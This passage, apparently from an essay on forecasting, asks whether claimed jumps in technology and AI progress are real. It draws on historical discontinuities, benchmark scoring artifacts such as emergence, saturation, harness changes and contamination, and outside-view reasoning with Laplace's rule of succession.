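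These figures are probably too high for technologies in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that someone already suspected of jumping. Its researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched for images of abrupt graphs, which gave them about ninety candidates. They studied 38 trends and found a discontinuity in 20 of them, or 53%. Suppose, hypothetically, that only 100 of 1,000 trends contain a discontinuity. If people nominate half of those 100 and one in twenty of the other 900, the list will have 95 trends, and 53% of them will contain a discontinuity, compared with 10% of all 1,000.

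AI Impacts therefore offers its results as a loose upper bound. Even this bound may be too low, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps. Grace now thinks large jumps are more common than she had believed, partly because several turned up where nobody had been looking for them.

### How steady progress in aircraft broke the Atlantic record

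Passenger liners held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic for most of the century before 1919. The record rose from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909, or 0.22 knots a year. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots. That gain of 80 knots equaled about 360 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts reports a lead of 351 years, after subtracting the time since the last record. The lead would be about a century if liner speeds were assumed to grow exponentially instead of linearly.

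The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 without a matching jump in aircraft speed. Between 1903 and 1976, the general airspeed record had only one discontinuity, in 1956, when it moved 19 years ahead of trend. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft became faster and flew further over the next sixteen years, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing. The record then rose to reflect all the gains in speed since 1903 at once.

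Grace found the same mechanism in the missile of 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Any missile that could make the crossing therefore had to be many times faster than an aircraft. Someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump years in advance.

When a new jump appears, it helps to look for another quantity that had to reach a minimum level before the record could move. If that quantity had been improving steadily, the jump is real and may matter a great deal, but it is not evidence that the underlying technology has sped up.

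### The Great Eastern on two curves

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern* was about six times larger by volume than any other ship in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, which were nearly as big as the largest civilian ships. If warships grew exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight.

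But the warships had been growing by a rising percentage. Their tonnage roughly fitted a hyperbola:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

The constants *c* and *d* make the denominator shrink by the same amount each year until it reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives an infinitely large ship. On this curve, a ship of any size would have appeared within 11 years of 1858. The *Great Eastern*'s lead therefore shrinks to 11 years in tonnage and 13 in weight.

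Neither trend curve is a satisfactory baseline. Measured against the exponential, the Navy's tonnage alone has eleven discontinuities, and a trend that exceeds its forecast so often is probably accelerating. The hyperbola removes all eleven, but it predicts something impossible, and no lead measured against it in 1858 could have exceeded 11 years. Ships also stopped following it. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere instead counted the years until a longer ship was built, which took 41 years.

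The owners never filled the ship's holds and eventually sold it at a loss to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables, including the successful one of 1866. An ambitious engineer had been able to build a ship that size before it made commercial sense.

AI trends raise the same difficulty. If progress is accelerating, an analyst who extends a steady exponential will keep finding new models ahead of schedule and may report each one as a separate breakthrough. The analyst could avoid these surprises by fitting a hyperbola, but would then have to predict infinite ability by a certain date.

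### A new source of energy

Nuclear weapons were far ahead of the trend in explosive power, whichever curve is fitted to it. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. That put them about 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend, or nearly four million years ahead of a linear one.

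Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release the far greater energy held in the nucleus, so improving chemical explosives would never have led to nuclear weapons. Grace lists three other features that may have made the jump so abrupt. First, by the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. Second, the Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Third, a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. A comment on *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, on the forum LessWrong, adds that uranium and plutonium were too scarce to build something small, learn from it and try again, as developers usually do.

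A technology can use new physics without jumping ahead of trend on every measure. AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power.

### Famous advances that stayed near the trend

AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, which led much of the field to take up deep learning. AI Impacts found that it was less than ten years ahead of the trend. The best entries had mislabelled 28.2% of images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. Measured against a straight line through the two earlier results, AlexNet was about three years ahead, though two points are hardly enough to establish a trend. A ten-year lead would have required an error rate below zero, so the finding is little help in judging how unusual AlexNet was.

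The evidence on chess is much better. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated the best programs for decades, and between 1984 and 2018 none was ten years ahead of the trend. Progress was so smooth that a program only about four years ahead in 2008 stands out on a chart of the ratings. Steady improvement had also brought computers past the level of the best human player by 1997, when one beat the world champion, though some people saw that win as a sudden breakthrough.

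Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American syphilis cases or deaths. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely, and the older drug it replaced, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked about as well for patients who took the older drug. Penicillin was far less unpleasant to take, but AI Impacts could find no good figures on how unpleasant the treatments were.

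Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 let one worker clean as much cotton in a day as the earlier trend would have reached 10 to 25 years later, though that trend is very uncertain. Two forgotten gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to have made much larger leaps, but they may only look that large because records of earlier machines are missing. American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Whitney's gin and continued on the same path afterwards.

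The fame of an advance is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead of its trend it was. Few people have heard of YBa2Cu3O7, a superconductor that jumped ahead of trend. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that trend lines often predict next year's value quite well but not what that value will mean in practice.

### What a jump suggests about the years after it

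Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace infers that further fast progress is much more likely after a discontinuity, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The record temperature for superconductivity fits this pattern well. It had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, jumped from about 35 to over 90 kelvin in 1987, and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

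Fourteen of the fifteen speed-ups and slowdowns came with a discontinuity, but someone who has just seen a discontinuity needs to know how often discontinuities come with a change of speed. Of the twenty trends with at least one discontinuity, fourteen (70%) also changed speed. The chance for any single discontinuity is lower, because the twenty trends had 88 between them, and many of those may not have changed the speed of progress.

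Some of the overlap comes from the method. The researchers usually recognised a new, faster trend only at its third point, so they compared its first two points with the old trend. If superconductors had switched from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year without any leap, a record set two years later would have been 11.4 kelvin higher. That is 28 years of progress at the old rate, so the record would have been 26 years ahead of the old trend.

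Some jumps are followed by long periods without further progress. The Pyramid of Djoser began a run of five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, but nobody built anything taller than the last one for nearly four thousand years. A new jump is a good reason to look closely at the next two or three records before concluding that the pace has changed, as Anthropic had to do after Claude Mythos Preview.

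### Testing whether a new result is surprising

A lead in years takes no account of how erratic the trend was before. AI Impacts left that to a researcher's judgement, but Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, show how to calculate it. They treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + μ + n

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. A lucky year has a permanent effect, because the next year starts from the new, lower cost. To forecast the cost τ years ahead, one starts from the latest value and adds the average change τ times. If the average comes from m past yearly changes, then:

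expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ represents the shocks that accumulate over the years. The term τ²/m arises because the forecaster has only estimated the drift, and the effect of any error in that estimate grows every year. Ten years ahead, the typical error is 7.7 times K for a forecaster with data on five past changes and 4.3 times K for one with sixteen.

To test a new result, divide its distance from the forecast by the square root of the expected squared error. Here is how surprising it would be if the cost of three technologies halved in one year, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and noise:

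| Technology | Usual yearly fall in cost | K | Position relative to trend | Distance from forecast, in typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 5.9 years ahead | 3.8 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 5 months ahead | 0.8 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 2 months behind | 0.2 (slower than forecast) |

Such a fall would be extraordinary for solar panels, though its 5.9-year lead is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. It would be a fairly good year for transistors and a slightly disappointing one for DNA sequencing.

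Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, by making forecasts from past dates up to twenty years ahead. Across more than 6,000 forecasts, errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good years tend to follow good years, and the model worked well once they allowed for this. The several sharp changes of trend in their data were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up, found that forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers have made are only slightly better than forecasts based on time alone.

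Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. On average, K, the measure of this year-to-year variation, was about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly improvement (both on the logarithmic scale). If AI behaves similarly, its yearly gain will be at least twice the usual size in about one year in ten, even if the underlying rate stays constant. One record year is therefore weak evidence of acceleration, though several in a row would be much stronger evidence. The comparison is rough because the data measure the costs of manufactured goods, not what a machine can do.

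The formula also needs more than three past changes to produce a result. ImageNet had only one when AlexNet appeared, and many later AI benchmarks were saturated within a few years of their release.

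## How steady progress can look like a jump in AI tests

Even a benchmark with a long record can mislead, because scores can jump while the underlying ability improves steadily or not at all. Whether a score misleads depends largely on how researchers choose the questions, run the test and mark the answers, and on what they compare the result with.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests give credit only if a system gets every step of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes t steps with probability p^t. For a task of 20 steps:

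| Accuracy per step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

Accuracy per step rises by 19 points across the table, while the task score rises by 81. Someone who sees only the task score will think the system has suddenly learned a job it could hardly do before.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that, of 19 language models, those trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply beyond that point. When the researchers examined each step separately, a trend fitted to the weaker models predicted how well the stronger ones would do at every step except the last. In one group of questions, the last step was a simple division, which is an unlikely place for a new ability to appear. The researchers think the smaller models had made too many mistakes in the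 earlier steps.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Arithmetic with long numbers was a prominent example. A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that most of the suddenness came from how the tests were scored.

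"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compared two ways of scoring the GPT-3 family's answers to multiplication and addition problems. The family's four models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The largest model seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when every digit had to be right, but performance improved smoothly with model size when the score was based on how many symbols in the same answers needed correcting.

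They also wrote more test questions, because a model that rarely succeeds can score zero on a short test. A model that gets 30% of digits right will get a whole five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts, so it will score zero on a 100-question test nearly four times in five. With more questions, every model in the family scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks with 39 preferred scoring methods. Two strict methods, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the sudden abilities that others had identified there. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so this share is not simply a result of nearly every task using only those two methods. Better evidence came from re-scoring one family of models on the same tasks with the Brier score, which isn't all-or-nothing, and finding that the jumps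 disappeared. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain sudden abilities by choosing a strict enough score.

A strict score can still be the right one for a user. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, so going from almost no correct totals to mostly correct ones makes a model much more useful to them, but it isn't evidence that the pace of research has changed.

### Abilities that do appear suddenly

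Scoring doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted test scores against training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of its training text. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested saved versions on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 11%.

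Du and colleagues found the same threshold when they measured the probability that models gave to the right exam answer, which can change gradually. The Brier score began to improve before the threshold, but they argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better answers. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in much smaller models, which mostly gained a given skill at about the same loss whatever their size.

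These results make it hard to predict when a particular ability will appear, because flat scores don't show when they will start to rise. But once the scores did start to rise, they climbed gradually, which suggests a hidden starting point more than a sudden leap.

Chance can also make steady progress look like a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of different sizes, varying only the random starting values among models of the same size. On an addition task, models of the same size often fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that hadn't. The share that succeeded was higher at larger sizes. Suppose the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A researcher who trains one model of each size might see three failures followed by two successes and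 report that the ability appears suddenly at the fourth size, even though the chance of success rises by the same amount at each step.

Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used a continuous measure of error, so strict marking can't be the whole explanation. They also retrained parts of two existing language models 80 times each on a mixture containing 10% exam questions. Some copies of the smaller model never learned to answer in multiple-choice form, while every copy of the larger one did. A model that starts answering "B" where it used to give no clear choice may gain 25 points on a four-option exam by chance, with no improvement in the subject itself.

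*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes. A skill such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared within a short stretch of training, at a point that varied from run to run. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. When the skill appeared, several attention heads (the parts of a model that select which earlier words to use) had learned the relevant pattern. Copying those patterns into the version of the model saved just before that point recovered most of the skill. The largest model had 410 million parameters, so the finding may not apply to today's systems.

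AI progress can be smooth overall even when single skills are learned suddenly. If a thousand skills each appear abruptly but at different times, a test that covers all of them will show a steady rise, while a test that covers only one will show a jump and may be the one that gets into the news. It is uncertain how often such irregularities occur. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a linear trend, after transformation, in only 39% of cases. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from this and later work that well-chosen scoring reduces the irregularity but doesn't remove it.

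### Why hard tests start near zero and then climb steeply

Because scores have a ceiling, steady improvement adds a different number of points each year. Suppose that a system's odds of answering correctly triple every year, starting from a score of 1%:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 21 | 45 | 71 | 88 | 96 | 99 |
| Gain (points) | – | 2 | 5 | 13 | 24 | 26 | 17 | 8 | 3 |

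The odds improved by the same factor every year, but a journalist who followed this test would probably report a breakthrough in year 5 and a slowdown in year 8. A small rise in the logarithm of the odds adds about five times as many points at a score of 50% as at 5%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same curve as Epoch's index and concedes that no single number really captures a model's ability.

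Benchmark designers make the steep part more likely by choosing questions that current systems fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, rejected any question that leading models answered correctly. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, discarded multiple-choice questions that two chosen models both got right. This is sensible, since a test that every system passes is useless. But because of this selection, scores start near zero, and any further progress soon takes them into the steep middle of the curve.

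Choosing questions that an older model fails can even make scores rise without any progress. For example, an older and a newer model of equal ability might each answer 400 of 1,000 draft questions, 300 of them the same. If the test's designers remove the 400 questions the older model can answer, it scores zero on the remaining 600, while the newer model answers 100 of them and scores 17%. Filtering against several different models reduces this effect, because it also removes questions that only some of them can answer.

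ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, shows how much the scale matters. Its designers look for gaps between what people and AI systems can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard set-up. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the same set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which runs the test, called Astra a "noticeable step-function change".

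| | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 55 | 20 |

Measured in odds, Astra's step was no larger than the one before it. The comparison is rough because it ignores the time between releases, the score reflects efficiency as well as success, and a small error in a score of 0.4% would change the first ratio a lot. Both steps are also very large, so I wouldn't call Astra an ordinary release. But the rise from 8% to 63% doesn't by itself show that improvement had sped up since the previous model.

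### Changes in the test itself

On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize published a second score for it, 99.9%, on the same games but with a different harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the state of a game and passes on its moves. In the standard harness, Astra had to write down anything it would need later. The other harness used OpenAI features that keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories instead of cutting them off. This run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard one. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

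OpenAI had found a similar effect in July 2026, when turning on these two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company had an interest in a higher score, but it reasonably complained that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses, and the apparent gain of 92 points is about two thirds larger than the 55-point gain when both models use the standard harness. With OpenAI's features on for both models, the gain is about 62 points, although Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's from a set that ARC Prize keeps partly private. Astra was far ahead of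 Sol in both comparisons. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other is closer to how customers use a model.

Faulty questions can also distort a trend, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which one of the company's models often failed, and found that at least 82 were faulty. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests for checking a model's fix required a particular solution, such as one using a function name that the task never mentioned, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the task. The faulty problems were nearly or completely impossible to solve fairly, so an honest solver could hardly score above 84% on the whole set.

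Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores, because the problems and their solutions are public and have ended up in training data. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all recite details of some official fixes. Gemini did so when given only a task's reference number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6 points, which equals the best score's gain over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the 31 solutions may have been lucky guesses, so one can't simply subtract them. Still, a slow rise near 80% may reflect the faulty tests, and a later jump could come from memorized answers.

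Epoch AI runs the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with its own software. On 12 February 2026, it substantially upgraded that software and changed the limits on how much text a model could use. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly as a result. Epoch re-tested important models and by default shows only the new results. A chart that combined the old and new results would show a jump in February even if no model had improved.

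### Weak comparisons

Researchers can report steady gains for years without any real improvement if each compares a carefully adjusted new method with an old one that hasn't been adjusted as carefully. Suppose an old method scores 70 as usually run and 75 when carefully adjusted. Ten teams each invent a method that also scores 75 and compare it with the figure of 70. They can all report a 5-point gain, even though none of their methods beats the adjusted old one.

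In 2020, the journalist Matthew Hutson described in *Science* several studies that found little or no progress in parts of AI. An MIT-led team evaluated 81 methods for trimming unneeded connections from neural networks and found no clear improvement over ten years. Another group re-tested seven neural networks that recommend products or films, and six failed to beat simpler methods that were years older, once the group had properly adjusted the older methods. Kevin Musgrave compared about a dozen training methods for image retrieval and found no gain in accuracy since 2006, and a review of search algorithms put their high point in 2009.

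These re-tests are old and cover narrow techniques. Systems also improved through larger models, more data and faster chips, so the re-tests don't suggest that AI as a whole stood still. They do suggest that a series of self-reported gains is more credible when one group tests the old and new systems under the same conditions.

Shared leaderboards solve part of this problem, but selective publication can inflate their ratings. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site uses the votes to rate each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few preferred companies test several models privately and publish only the rating of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the top rating by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings,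 a model with that lead wins 64% of votes against the other.

Some of the gain from testing several variants is real if the variants differ, but companies gained an advantage even when their variants were identical or nearly so. A company can therefore get a one-time jump in the rankings when it starts testing ten variants at a time. It gains much less by continuing, because its next model has to beat a rating that already includes the advantage.

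### What ChatGPT added

For most people, the most abrupt change in AI was the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-3 since 2020 and to versions trained to follow instructions since January 2022. ChatGPT used a later model from the same line, which had finished training early in 2022. OpenAI trained it further on conversations and put it on a free web page that anyone could use without programming.

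*Emergence* (2025) says some people had thought such abilities were a decade away or impossible, and compares the effect on the field to a phase transition, such as water freezing. It credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison rigorous. But their paper appeared in June, five months before ChatGPT, and was about abilities that appear as models get larger, so it can't show that the best available system improved abruptly in November.

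A better explanation is that most people hadn't been following AI progress. If models gain 10 points a year, someone who tries one in late 2019 and the next in late 2022 sees a gain of 30 points at once. A programmer who tried every release would see the same gain spread over three years. As with the first flights across the Atlantic, earlier progress had little effect until the technology crossed a threshold. For AI, that meant becoming easy and reliable enough for ordinary use.

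Experts seem to have been surprised too, since ChatGPT met milestones from the survey that Grace and colleagues ran that summer sooner than respondents had forecast. This could mean that progress was faster than the experts thought, or that many of them hadn't followed the latest systems, as their late forecast for poker suggests. Epoch's index shows no speed-up until well over a year after ChatGPT's release, though its early scores may be unreliable. The number of people using AI and the amount of money going into it did jump with the release.

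### Progress that tests hide

Tests can also make fast progress look slow. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the arithmetic of long tasks around. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct mistakes, the longest task it completes with success rate s has this many steps:

number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

Researchers gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named some of the words and asked for a running total of their numbers. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 such steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If those are the lengths at which a model succeeds half the time, and its error rate is constant, they correspond to accuracies of about 99.97% and 99.84% per step. On a test of 1,000 single steps, the two models would make perhaps zero and two mistakes, a difference too small to tell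 them apart, even though GPT-5 can carry out nearly five times as many steps in a long task.

The formula is only a guide, because accuracy isn't constant. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and that larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reasoned in writing first avoided the problem. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100.

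Many familiar benchmarks can no longer show differences like these. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used tests. The paper tries to recover some of the lost information from how models reach their answers. An AI judge compared transcripts from pairs of models on questions both had solved, and the researchers used its judgments to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was about a fifth of what it would have been if they had assumed every new model was as good as the average old one.

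That assumption is easy to beat, and the method did worse in earlier periods. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so the method failed when there was an unusually large change to detect.

A logarithmic chart can hide a change that matters to users even when the measurements are good. Suppose the cost of having AI do a certain job falls from $500 to $50 to $5 in successive years, and a person charges $20 for the same job. The chart shows a straight line, and an analyst can correctly report that the trend hasn't changed. But in the third year the AI becomes cheaper than the person, and the chart doesn't show this unless someone marks the $20 on it.

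## How much past false alarms should count against a new claim

Measurements alone rarely settle a claim of unprecedented progress, so a listener also has to decide how much earlier booms should count against it. Psychologists faced a smaller version of this problem when they studied why people greatly underestimate how long their projects will take.

### The case for the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. Each member guessed how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on curricula how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert had already known how other teams had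 fared when he made his own guess, but it was in the same range as everyone else's.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told this story in a 1993 paper that gave the inside and outside views their names. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already proposed a remedy in 1979. A forecaster should find the average outcome of similar cases, make an estimate from the details of the new case, and then pull that estimate towards the average:

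corrected estimate = average + r × (own estimate − average)

The factor r measures how well estimates of this kind have predicted outcomes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If similar curricula took eight years on average, the team guessed two, and r was 0.3, the corrected estimate would be 6.2 years.

The outside view can take account of what is special about a case, by checking how often special features of that kind have made a difference before. Enthusiasts in most AI booms could point to faster computers and striking demonstrations, so these should get a low r. Nobody knows the right r for a measured acceleration, because earlier booms had no comparable measurements.

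### Choosing the past cases

In June 2008, Robin Hanson applied the outside view to the whole history of economic growth. By his estimates, humanity's output doubled roughly every 225,000 years when people hunted, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industrialization. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another speed-up of similar size would make output double every three weeks to three months, and Hanson thought intelligent machines were the most likely cause.

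Hanson has also argued from the record of past automation booms that the present one will disappoint. The two forecasts are consistent, since he expects the great change to come much later. But a forecaster who knew only one of these histories would expect an upheaval from the record of growth or a let-down from the record of booms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now MIRI, answered Hanson the same month. He accepted the outside view for cases like student projects, because a new project resembles past ones about as closely as they resemble each other. Hunting, farming and industry have much less in common with each other or with a machine that redesigns itself. He thought forecasters need a theory of what causes growth for such cases.

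Hanson distrusted theories devised for a single case and preferred concepts that economists had already tested on many ordinary ones. That November he offered a test of Yudkowsky's idea that a system which improves its own tools could race ahead of everyone else. Douglas Engelbart's group spent the 1960s building computer tools, including the mouse, partly to make its own members better at building tools, and it did not outrun the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had done little to improve the brains that had to invent the next ones. Hanson and Yudkowsky could only debate how much tools help to invent better tools, but researchers can now begin to measure it because AI systems do some of the inventing at AI companies.

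In a 2010 essay, Yudkowsky complained that people use the outside view to end arguments by naming one reference class and refusing to discuss any other. His complaint has some merit, because a critic can group a forecast of rapid AI progress with prophecies of a new age, which have all failed so far, while an enthusiast can group it with electrification.

Past AI booms are still a good guide to how readily people announce a breakthrough, because researchers and investors compete for money and attention much as they did in 1984. The technology has changed far more than these incentives, so the failure of rule-based programs in the late 1980s is weak evidence about what large neural networks can do, but it is a good reason to discount excited talk about them.

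### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a boom counts as a success only if it delivers what its promoters promised, and that every earlier boom failed. The simplest way to turn this record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession:

chance of success next time = (past successes + 1) ÷ (past trials + 2)

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the rule follows from two assumptions. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n failures, each value of p keeps a weight of (1 − p)^n, and the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2). Two failures therefore give a 1/4 chance of success on the next trial, three give 1/5 and seven give 1/9. Historians and other writers count between one and five completed booms, and someone who also counts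 smaller waves of excitement might reach seven.

A bare claim of record progress hardly changes these figures. If someone makes such a claim in 99% of the booms that will deliver and in 90% of those that won't, its likelihood ratio is 1.1. A measurement that is four times likelier in a boom that will deliver makes a large difference:

| Earlier booms, all failures | By Laplace's rule | After a bare claim (ratio 1.1) | After strong evidence (ratio 4) |
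|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 27% | 57% |
| 3 | 20% | 22% | 50% |
| 7 | 11% | 12% | 33% |

The quality of the new evidence usually matters more than the exact number of past booms. With three failures, for example, the odds for a new claim start at 1 to 4, and a good measurement that multiplies them by four makes them even. Going from two failures to seven divides the odds by only 2.7, so one such measurement more than makes up for five extra failed booms.

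The likelihood ratio depends on the hypothesis. A measured acceleration might be ten times as likely if progress has actually sped up as if it hasn't, but only twice as likely if the boom will deliver everything its promoters promised as if it won't, because progress can speed up and still fall short of those promises.

Laplace used his rule of succession to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He took the Earth to be 5,000 years old, which meant 1,826,213 past sunrises and a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun would not rise the next day. Critics called this absurd, although Laplace had added that anyone who knew what causes sunrises should be far more certain. The rule uses only the count of past cases, so applying it to AI booms leaves out everything people know about computers.

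Laplace's rule also gives no probability to the possibility that AI booms never deliver. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a version that does, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) reconstructs. In it, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(n + 2)², the square of Laplace's figure. This corresponds to giving "never" a 50% chance before the first trial. After three failures the chance is 1/25, and new evidence with a likelihood ratio of four raises it only to 14%. Two people who agree about the history and the new evidence can therefore end up at 50% and 14%, depending on whether they took "never" seriously at the start.

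Counting related results as independent distorts the sum much more. Suppose that each of three benchmarks jumps in 80% of the booms that will deliver and in 20% of the others, and that all three have jumped. If they were independent, their ratios would multiply to 64. But if they contain similar problems and developers train for all of them in the same way, then once one has jumped, each of the others might follow in 96% of successful booms and 80% of failures. Each extra result then has a ratio of only 1.2:

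| How the three jumps count | Combined ratio | Chance, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| As the same result three times | 4 | 50% |
| As related results | 5.8 | 59% |
| As independent results | 64 | 94% |

The test scores that surprised the forecasters of 2022 were related in this way. Skeptics can make the same mistake by counting related failures separately. Counting the Japanese, American, British and European computing programmes of the 1980s as four failed booms instead of one raises the number of failures from three to six, and lowers Laplace's estimate of the chance of success from 1/5 to 1/8.

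### An event that can happen only once

The record of attempts to build AGI must consist entirely of failures until one succeeds, just as the record of powered flight did before 1903. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to work out how much such a record should lower expectations. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and learned only how much effort was going into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI yet.

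Laplace's rule gives this person strange answers. With each year as a trial, it puts the chance of AGI in 1956 at 50% and the chance within ten years at 91%. If a trial lasts two years, the ten-year figure drops to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the figure rises to 99%, though nothing about AI has changed. Davidson therefore replaced it with a more general rule:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

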